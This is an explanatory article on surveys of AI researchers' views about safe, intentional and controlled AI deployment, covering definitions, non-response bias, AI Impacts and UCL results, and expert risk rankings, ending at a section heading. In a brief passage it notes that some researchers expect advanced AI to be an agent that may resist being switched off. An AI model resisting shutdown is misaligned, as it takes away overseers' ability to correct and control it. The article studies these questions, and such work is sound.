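# Do AI researchers agree that AI should be deployed safely, intentionally and under control?

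## What the claim says and how agreement can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers build and study computer systems that do work that once needed a person, such as writing programs, reading medical scans or holding a conversation. They disagree about how soon these systems will match people, which dangers matter most and what governments should do. A common claim is that they still agree that AI should be deployed safely, intentionally and under human control.

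Deployment means putting an AI system into use. A company deploys a model when it sells access to it, uses it internally, or publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them (an open-weight model). The claim as usually worded does not cover development, the building of the system, though some of the sharpest disputes are about what companies should build at all and how fast.

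### What the three words can mean

"Safe" can mean that harm stays acceptably low, but this leaves open which harms count and who must find them acceptable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list of research aims from an international meeting of AI scientists, explains the word as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure". A chatbot that invents court cases is unsafe by this definition, even if nobody dies. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey from University College London, also count threats to livelihoods and democracies as risks. Other researchers use "safety" mainly for the prevention of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Because the word is used in these different ways, two people can both want safe AI but worry about entirely different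 harms.

"Intentional" can mean only that somebody decided to release the system, or it can also mean that whoever decided had weighed the consequences and was free to say no. A company that ships a model this week because a rival will ship next week has acted intentionally only in the first sense. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building rules into AI chips, says that all parties would probably like to supervise their systems properly, but each may cut supervision to gain an advantage. It suggests requiring every party to spend a certain amount of computing power on supervision. If intentional deployment depends on such a rule, one careful company cannot achieve it alone.

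"Controlled" has at least three meanings in the literature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "control" for monitoring a system and intervening after its deployment. *Structured access* (2022) is about control over users, who reach the model through a service that limits what they can do with it, instead of receiving a copy. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a group of Chinese and Western scientists goes further by recommending red lines, which are limits that no benefit can excuse crossing. Under their recommendations, a system that crosses one must shut down immediately, along with all its copies.

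An open-weight model can be under control in one of these senses but not in another. Once other people have copies, the developer cannot restrict how they use them or shut down every copy, but a hospital that runs its own copy can still monitor it and switch it off. So a researcher who favours open-weight models and a colleague who wants them banned can both sincerely say they want AI under control.

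### Five levels of agreement

Suppose the words are settled. People can still agree on an aim and part ways over what follows from it. Take the danger that an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon:

1. The goal: AI should not help anyone make such a weapon.
2. The priority: developers and governments should put more money and staff into preventing it, and accept less of something else.
3. Particular practices: developers should test each new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) for this ability before release.
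4. The speed of development: if the tests are not yet good enough, developers should slow down until they are.
5. Binding law: a government should be able to fine a developer who skips the tests, or block the release.

Hardly anyone rejects the goal. The other levels require someone to give something up, so agreement with them is more informative. Supporting one of these levels doesn't imply supporting another. Someone may want a law on testing but no slowdown at all, or may want a slower pace but not trust any government to set it.

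Surveys and statements cover different questions, and headlines tend to blur them. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked conference authors how much society should prioritise safety research and, separately, what rate of progress would make them most optimistic. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) presents experts' ratings of practices, including audits by outside parties, for companies working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. The Chinese and Western scientists want governments to require such audits. A researcher could easily endorse an audit as good practice but oppose making it compulsory.

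### Who counts as an AI researcher

Grace and colleagues wrote to every author they could find who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. O'Donovan and colleagues compiled a broader list of 165,226 people with AI papers in an online preprint archive, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Of those who responded, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Company staff, who build the most capable models, were a minority of respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues expect the views of company staff to become harder to find out as research moves into firms with reasons for secrecy.

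Conference authors know how the models work, but most have not studied what the models may do to society. In the 2023 survey, only 10.3% described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Safety specialists have studied these effects, but many entered the field because they were already worried. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety specialists, discloses that everyone the interviewer approached accepted existential risk from AI to some degree. It also discloses that nobody took part from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential safety organisation that many of the interviewees criticised. Scholars of AI and society, who work in fields such as law or sociology, may never publish at a machine learning conference, so a list of conference authors can miss them.

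Estimates of AI risk can vary widely depending on who is asked. Grace and colleagues report a 2022 forecasting study that asked several groups how likely AI is to drive humanity extinct by 2100. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 0.38%, AI experts 3%, and specialists in existential risk 4.75%. The last group had only 15 people, so its exact figure is unreliable, but a gap of more than tenfold is still notable. The 2023 survey found a smaller difference among its respondents. Those who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts gave a median of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little. The survey can't show whether thinking about these impacts makes people worry or whether worried people think about them more. One sensible response is to keep the groups separate, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*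 (2025) does with its 111 respondents from academia, industry and AI safety.

### How surveys and open letters mislead

The response rate is the share of people invited to a survey who answered it, but researchers count answers differently. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 who started the questionnaire. Their analysis covers 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. Grace and colleagues emailed 20,066 addresses, removed 1,607 that failed, and counted the 2,778 people who entered any answer, which gives 15%. Both rates are ordinary for the field. In earlier surveys that Grace and colleagues list, 524 of 2,652 machine learning authors answered in 2019 (20%), and 327 of 6,323 computational linguists answered in 2022 (5%).

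A low response rate biases a survey's results when the people who don't answer think differently from those who do. The invitation can cause this. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI specialists in 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI's ambitions, refused to take part. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a later posting of their results, includes his reply: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Researchers now try to give sceptics less to object to. The recruitment emails for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) told researchers only that the survey was about AI, but the response rate was still just 6.2%.

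Some surveys do not try to reach the whole field. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 32 men and 14 women rated most of the practices. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, received 53 responses, fewer than its organisers wanted, and some may have come from people who got the link from a colleague. Surveys like these can show what a group of informed people recommends, but not what share of AI researchers would agree, because the organisers chose the group.

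Wording also changes answers, sometimes illogically. Grace and colleagues asked one random group when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked another group about every occupation instead, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. In the same survey, the median chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined.

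Vague terms also make survey answers hard to interpret. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left "AGI" and "open source" undefined, and warn that the answers depend on how each person understood them. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) similarly criticizes a large American survey of experts and the public for not establishing what respondents meant by "AI". A definition does not always help. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risk, with examples from long-term existential risk to policy for the public benefit. Some respondents saw a version that added work on bias, and their answers hardly differed, which suggests that the change in wording mattered little. It also means that a person who fears discriminatory software and a person who fears extinction can give the same answer.

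Agreement with a statement measures very little if nobody defends the opposite, and nobody would sign a declaration that AI should be deployed carelessly. A question that forces a choice is a better measure. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 77% prioritized an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI, and 23% prioritized AGI. The question gave people who disagreed with the majority an option to choose, though each respondent still decided what "acceptable" meant.

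Open letters have no response rate. Organisers publish the signatories' names but seldom say how many people they asked. Someone missing from the list may have disagreed with the text, disliked the organisers, feared an employer's reaction or never seen the letter. If 1,000 of the 165,226 authors in the London list signed a letter, we would know only that 0.6% of them agreed with it. A letter is better evidence of what particular people are willing to sign than of how widely researchers agree, and that can matter a good deal when those people run laboratories.

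### What a low response rate does to a majority

Suppose a survey team invites 1,000 researchers and 150 answer, a response rate of 15%. Of those 150, 105 (70%) agree with some statement. What share of the 1,000 agrees?

The team knows nothing about the other 850. If every one of them disagrees, the total in favour is still 105, or 10.5% of those invited. If every one of them agrees, it is 955, or 95.5%. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, give the general rule. Write *r* for the response rate and *m* for the share of respondents who agree. The share among everyone invited then lies between

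*m* × *r*  and  *m* × *r* + (1 − *r*).

The distance between the two ends is 1 − *r*, the fraction who stayed silent. Collecting more answers at the same response rate does not shrink it. Here is what the rule gives for the response rates of real surveys of researchers, if 70% of respondents agreed with something:

| Survey | Response rate | Possible share among all invited |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning authors, 2019 | 20% | 14% to 94% |
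| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 15% | 10.5% to 95.5% |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2024 | 6.2% | 4.3% to 98.1% |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | 5% | 3.5% to 98.5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4% | 2.8% to 98.8% |

Dominitz and Manski apply the same reasoning to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, which had a response rate of 1.4%. The usual analysis gave Donald Trump 54.4% of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2.5 points. An analysis that assumed nothing about the people who did not respond gave him 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

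Statisticians have long found such worst-case ranges too wide to use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried them on survey data in 1953 and gave them up as too conservative. The ends of the range require very odd behaviour. The true share could be 10.5% only if every invited researcher who agrees had answered, along with only 5% of those who disagree. A more believable bias would distort the result less. For an even split among the invited to become 70% agreement among respondents, people who agree would have to be about 2.3 times as likely to answer as people who disagree. That factor is the same at a 4% response rate as at 15%. A low response rate leaves more room for bias, but it is not itself evidence of bias.

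How much non-response matters depends on how different non-respondents are from respondents. To check this, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to reply. Three did, and their forecasts were not noticeably more sceptical, but three people are too few to settle much.

Another check compares known characteristics of respondents with those of everyone invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the organisation behind the 2023 conference survey, reports that women responded at about 66% of the base rate and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84%. If opinion skewed participation as strongly as gender did, by a factor of about 1.5, then 70% among respondents would mean between 61% and 78% among everyone invited. Dominitz and Manski show how to use a different assumption, which limits how far nonrespondents' views differ from respondents' views.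 With a limit of 10 percentage points, the range is 61.5% to 78.5% at a 15% response rate, and only slightly wider at 4%.

Such ranges are reliable only if the assumption behind them holds. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a common correction, which gives more weight to respondents of a type that seldom answers, judged by field, publication record, career stage and earlier engagement with AI. This corrects an imbalance between types, but it doesn't help if worried researchers are more likely to answer than unworried researchers of the same type. AI Impacts offers partial evidence against such a bias in its own survey. Respondents who had thought little about AI's social impacts, and so had little reason to seek out the questionnaire, gave the same 5% median for extinction or similar disempowerment as the whole sample. AI Impacts also concedes that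 some people refuse because of their opinions, perhaps 10% of non-respondents according to a very small informal poll.

Comparisons within one survey are more reliable. The same people are missing from every question, so a bias that inflates support for a goal will often also inflate support for a related law. If 70% of respondents back the goal and 35% back the law, the difference between them is usually more reliable than either figure alone.

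## Surveys of conference authors on safety research and the speed of progress

AI Impacts surveyed AI conference authors in 2016, 2022 and 2023 using nearly identical questions. By 2023, seven in ten respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. They were divided on the speed of progress, with 35% preferring a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one.

### Who received the questionnaire

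In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to take a survey. The 2022 survey went to only a random half of the authors, because another survey team was using the other half of the addresses. Of those invited, 738 (17%) answered. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal, which widened the range of specialties and helped raise the number of respondents to 2,778.

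Adding venues does not seem to have changed the survey's results, since the 58% of respondents in 2023 who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same views as the whole sample.

Payment probably raised the response rate. Before the main mailing in October 2023, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one-twentieth of the addresses and nothing to another twentieth. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes, and the invitation described its topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people's views on risk would not affect whether they took part. Of those who answered any questions in 2023, 95% finished, up from 73% the year before.

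The team compared public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. The largest gap was in employment, with people working in industry only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This made little difference to the results on extinction risk, since academics and industry staff both gave a median of 5%. But industry staff could differ from academics on how fast AI should advance, because that question concerns their own work.

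### More safety research

Grace and colleagues put most questions to a random subset of respondents to keep the questionnaire short. In the 2023 survey, 1,329 people said how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". They could choose "much less", "less", "about the same", "more" or "much more". The table shows the share who chose "more" or "much more".

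| Year | Answers to this question | Want more safety research | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | ±7.6 points |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% | ±5.6 points |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | ±2.5 points |

The margins of error come from the standard formula for a random sample, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* the number of answers. They do not cover bias from non-response. The 19-point rise between 2016 and 2022 is about twice its margin of error (9.4 points), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The further 2-point rise by 2023 could easily be due to chance.

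The results may have changed between 2016 and 2023 because newcomers held different views, rather than because earlier participants changed their minds. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for only five years, so about half of the sample had probably entered it after the first survey.

The word "currently" also complicates the comparison. If the world was doing more safety research in 2023 than in 2016, someone whose view of the right amount hadn't changed should have been less likely to ask for more. But the share asking for more rose, so either researchers came to think the right amount was larger, or they saw safety work falling further behind AI's capabilities.

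Most respondents were concerned about harms other than extinction. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. It was 71% for worsening inequality.

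In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Researchers can hold this view and still want more safety research.

The weakness of the 70% figure is that the question didn't mention anything society would have to give up. Grace and colleagues came closer to posing a real choice in a set of questions about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell warns that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". An AI system might pursue the literal goal someone gave it and wreck things the person cared about but forgot to mention.

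In 2023, 41% of respondents called this a very important problem, and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. Most (57%) also thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Although respondents broadly supported safety research, they did not generally think working on this problem today was more valuable than working on other AI problems. They may have thought it was too early to make progress, or that other problems were just as pressing.

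### Faster or slower

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future". Respondents answered as follows (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding):

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
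| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

In the survey, 62% of respondents did not want AI to speed up and 66% did not want it to slow down, so both supporters and opponents of slowing down could truthfully cite a majority. The closest thing to a common view was moderation, since 80% chose the current speed or something near it. Three times as many respondents wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower progress. The survey took place about half a year after a widely publicised open letter had called for a pause.

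For this question, respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes one of the usual arguments against slowing down, that a careful company or country would fall behind a reckless one. Even so, 39% preferred faster progress. So at least some of the disagreement is about whether speed is good for humanity, which an international agreement binding everyone would not resolve.

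Roughly half or more of the respondents who wanted more safety research did not want AI progress to slow down. Overall, 70% wanted more safety research and 66% did not want slower progress. These shares add up to 136%, so at least 36% of respondents must have held both views. By the same arithmetic, at least 9% wanted both more safety research and faster progress. The true overlaps are probably larger, but these figures are approximate because different random subsets of respondents may have answered the two questions.

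That position is coherent, because a researcher might expect safety work to go better with more capable models to study, or want society to spend more on both safety and capabilities. The 70% figure is therefore not evidence of support for a slowdown.

Respondents expected faster progress in 2023 than they had in 2022. The year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while support for more safety research rose by only two points.

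Grace and colleagues also presented respondents with the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, AI would speed up its own improvement, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent in 2023 gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct.

### Estimates of extinction

Researchers may be split over speed because many expect great benefits and also take disaster seriously. In 2023, 68% thought AI that beats people at every task was more likely to have good long-run outcomes than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. If both are possible, slower progress gives more time to avoid disaster but also delays benefits such as cures and wealth.

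Grace and colleagues used four questions to ask about the worst outcomes. Each respondent got the question about long-run impact plus one of the other three.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, once AI beats people at every task | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
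| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |

The medians look stable, but individual answers vary widely. On the question about long-run impact, the average answer was 9%, well above the median, because a minority gave much higher numbers. That average was down from 14% in 2022, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. In the year after ChatGPT's release, as governments and newspapers took up AI risk, these researchers became somewhat less pessimistic on this measure, even though they came to expect powerful AI sooner.

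Other surveys produced lower numbers. In the 2019 survey of machine learning authors, cited by Grace and colleagues, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In the 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 5% might reasonably answer either way.

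### Dietterich's objection and Grace's reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was among the roughly 20,000 people invited in 2023, but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. He would rather see funding for careful analysis of each risk and benefit, and doubts that most respondents did any such analysis before answering.

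Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism by which it would happen. In his view, this distracts from more urgent problems that AI is already causing.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should find out. She did not want this to crowd out everything else. AI Impacts later defended the method, adding that people had often assumed nobody working in AI worried about extinction. It said this could reassure the public if it were true, but that even rough guesses are enough to show it is false. It also argued that governments have to guess, because any decision to speed up or regulate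 a technology depends on a guess about its effects.

Dietterich is right about the assumption in the long-run impact question. But the other three questions did not require respondents to assume that such a machine would exist, and their medians were the same or higher, so the assumption does not seem to explain the 5%.

A more serious problem is that people are bad at estimating the probability of rare events. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some unlikely events gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who did not. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. Still, "5%" from someone who has never thought about the question may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are rough and recommends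 more dedicated analysis over acting on the exact figures.

Some critics are suspicious of the survey's funding because one of its two funders, Open Philanthropy, promotes effective altruism. This movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human survival. AI Impacts answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money also went to paying respondents, to attract people with no special interest in the topic. Readers can check the question wording themselves, which is a better safeguard than either side's account of the motives.

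Dietterich's criticism weakens the results on safety research and speed much less, because neither question required respondents to believe that AI will surpass people. The speed question had two faster options and two slower ones, and did not mention extinction. The safety question mentioned existential risk only as one example among several.

Dietterich's refusal raises the possibility that others with his views looked at the questionnaire and left. In 2023, 3,270 people opened it and 492 of them answered nothing. If none of those 492 wanted more safety research, the share in favour would fall from 70% to 59%, still a clear majority. This calculation leaves out the much larger number of people who never opened the questionnaire.

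In Scientific American, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticizes the 2023 survey for leaving out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics and fairness. Researchers who study the harms of AI could therefore be included only if they also published at a conference it covered. This omission affects every question, including the ones on safety research and the speed of progress, and paying respondents or sending them reminders cannot fix it.

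Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, also suspects that busy senior people rarely reply. The data partly support this, as authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But highly cited respondents had typical views on extinction. About 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

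### Halting research until control is complete

None of the AI Impacts questions offered the option of stopping. For a 2025 report, the AAAI asked 475 respondents about a similar option, which was that researchers should halt work aimed at AGI until there is a way to fully control such systems. About 70% opposed it.

This result can be consistent with the 77% in the same survey who put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI, because a researcher can give AGI a low priority without wanting to stop other people from studying it. "Fully" also sets a standard of control that hardly any technology meets, and someone who supports a high standard of safety might still refuse to make perfection a condition for doing research.

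Many respondents may also have seen no emergency, since 76% in the same survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. If the danger seems distant, a halt has obvious drawbacks now and few benefits. Someone who opposed a halt for this reason could come to support one if their forecast changed, even if they were willing to accept as much risk as before.

The proposition was also about research rather than deployment. Respondents could oppose a halt to research and still believe that nobody should deploy an AGI system before people can control it. The result does show that most of these respondents did not think work on building such systems had to stop until people could control them.

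Respondents to the 2024 University College London survey were still divided on how fast AI should be developed. About 40% opposed developing it as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. Tech Brew (2025) reports that those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development.

All of these answers predate the events of 2026. The combined forecast in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was that an AI researcher's job would not be fully automated until after 2047. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

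That figure is not directly comparable with the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, because the 2023 question had no option to stop and was about AI progress in general. Some researchers have probably changed their minds. But a researcher who wants faster progress in medical imaging and a halt to the largest new models could have answered "somewhat faster" in 2023 and joined the majority in 2026 without any change of view.

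## What researchers mean by safe and by controllable

Researchers who want AI to be safe and controllable often have different dangers in mind. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers in 2024 what worried them most, no worry came up in more than 11% of the answers, and only about 3% mentioned existential risk. Specialists in AI risk also differed over their top concerns in late 2025, even after reading each other's reasons. Another survey suggests that researchers disagree about control partly because some expect advanced AI to be a tool that people can always switch off, while others expect an agent that may resist.

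### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues collected the survey answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They published the first results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and a fuller analysis in March 2026. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, a news report on the first results, notes that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Opinions may have changed since then.

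The 4,260 respondents came from 92 countries, although the questionnaire was only in English. Of those who named their country, a quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. Most respondents (71%) had a doctorate, 81% were men, and three-quarters had jobs that mostly involved AI.

According to Tech Brew, 54% of these researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks than benefits. By comparison, 28% of the British public saw more risks than benefits in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics.

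"About equal" could describe someone who expects low risks and low benefits or someone who expects high levels of both. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, in which the largest group, 41%, saw high risks and high benefits.

Although 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, only 29% wanted it developed as quickly as possible, so at least 25% of respondents must have been optimists who did not support the fastest development.

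Respondents also had a broad idea of harm. From a list of possible negative effects, 77% picked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent, 59% cybercrime and 47% a loss of social contact. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. A researcher who objects to how a company got its training data could find a model unacceptable even if it passed every test for dangerous abilities.

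### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 written answers. They first tried software that detects topics automatically, but it didn't help, so they sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer to up to three of them. Here are some of the results:

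| Worry | Share of answers, summer 2024 |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Lack of human oversight in decisions | 1.9% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Several of these worries are about different kinds of control. "Alignment and control" is the worry that AI will not follow human values or stay under human control. People worried about concentrated power did not want a few companies to control AI, and those worried about oversight did not want important decisions left to algorithms. People with any of these worries could sign a call for human control of AI, but a system that perfectly obeyed one very powerful company would make the concentration of power worse.

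The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team drew its categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. The three categories of alignment and control, existential risk, and disempowerment add up to at most 8.4%. Including two vaguer categories, "advanced AI" and "safety", raises the total to at most 12%. The true totals may be lower because one answer can count in several categories.

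Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However one groups the answers, most researchers did not name loss of control or extinction as their main worry. The misuse figures are hard to interpret because, as Karanam found, few people said what kind of misuse they had in mind. A government that wanted to act on this worry would not know whether to focus on criminals, armies or careless office workers.

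People can worry a lot about things other than their top concern. In the UCL results, 77% of respondents ticked misinformation as a concern when they could tick several boxes, but only 8.8% of the written answers named it. If the ratio were the same for existential risk, about 30% would have ticked it, though there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio.

Respondents' worries also varied with what they expected AI to become. About half (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2% and 10%, respectively. It makes sense for researchers who think AGI may never arrive to worry less about losing control of it than about people trusting today's systems too much.

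### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities, as AI Impacts does in its surveys of conference authors. They argue that this approach treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and reveals little about how varied or uncertain researchers' views are. They also think asking for the probability of extinction excludes other ideas of what the risks are.

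AI Impacts had criticised the UCL survey before the 2026 paper came out. It pointed to the 4% response rate and said the UCL team had reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. It also objected that the team had not explained how it chose whom to survey, and had apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

The 2026 paper resolves some of these complaints. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they invited a random sample of authors from four computer science categories of a preprint archive. They analysed only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which seems to account for the 1,058 missing ones.

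The complaint about response rates still holds when the two surveys are compared on the same basis. About 14% of the people AI Impacts contacted finished its questionnaire, compared with 5.3% of those the UCL team contacted. The UCL team offered no payment and acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

A median can hide a wide range of views, as the UCL team points out, but so does reducing thousands of written answers to "3% worry about existential risk." Researchers who ask for probabilities can also publish the distribution of answers, as Grace and colleagues did.

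The two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which was also the conference authors' most common concern. AI Impacts says that AI researchers commonly seem to express more concern about issues other than extinction. It has continued to ask for forecasts, most recently in its 2024 survey, presented in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

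### What risk specialists fear

If researchers differ partly because most have not studied AI's risks, specialists might agree more. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* using the Delphi method, which consults experts in several rounds. Participants anonymously give ratings and reasons, see the group's ratings and comments, and can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with famous colleagues, and reading other people's reasons can clear up misunderstandings.

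The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three. Participants needed at least two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Most came from universities or other research organisations, and only nine reported working for a frontier AI company. Some were policy advisers or risk managers rather than people who build or study AI systems. Saeri and colleagues found participants through invitations, referrals and a public form, and warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts.

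Participants considered 24 risks, but rated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people were eligible to rate each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Suppose an expert gives 10% to minor harm (2), 40% to substantial (3), 35% to severe (4) and 15% to catastrophic (5). The expected severity is then

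0.10 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.55.

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by the average across experts. The top five, assuming that governments and companies do nothing new about AI risk, were:

| Risk | Average severity | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
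| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The scores are too close for the order to mean much, but the list shows how different the leading dangers are. Testing a model's knowledge of weapons could help with some of them, but it would not stop a few companies from gaining too much power. The high rating for competition reflects a concern about whether deployment is really intentional, since developers in a race may release unsafe systems.

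"Catastrophe" here is also much broader than extinction, and includes more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm, so two experts could both give a 20% chance of catastrophe while one is thinking of an engineered virus and the other of a wave of cybercrime.

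The experts expected precautions to help. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if nothing new is done. If organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the experts put only five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. The study did not specify those efforts, so one expert may have imagined strict laws while another imagined some extra testing by companies.

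### How far the specialists agreed

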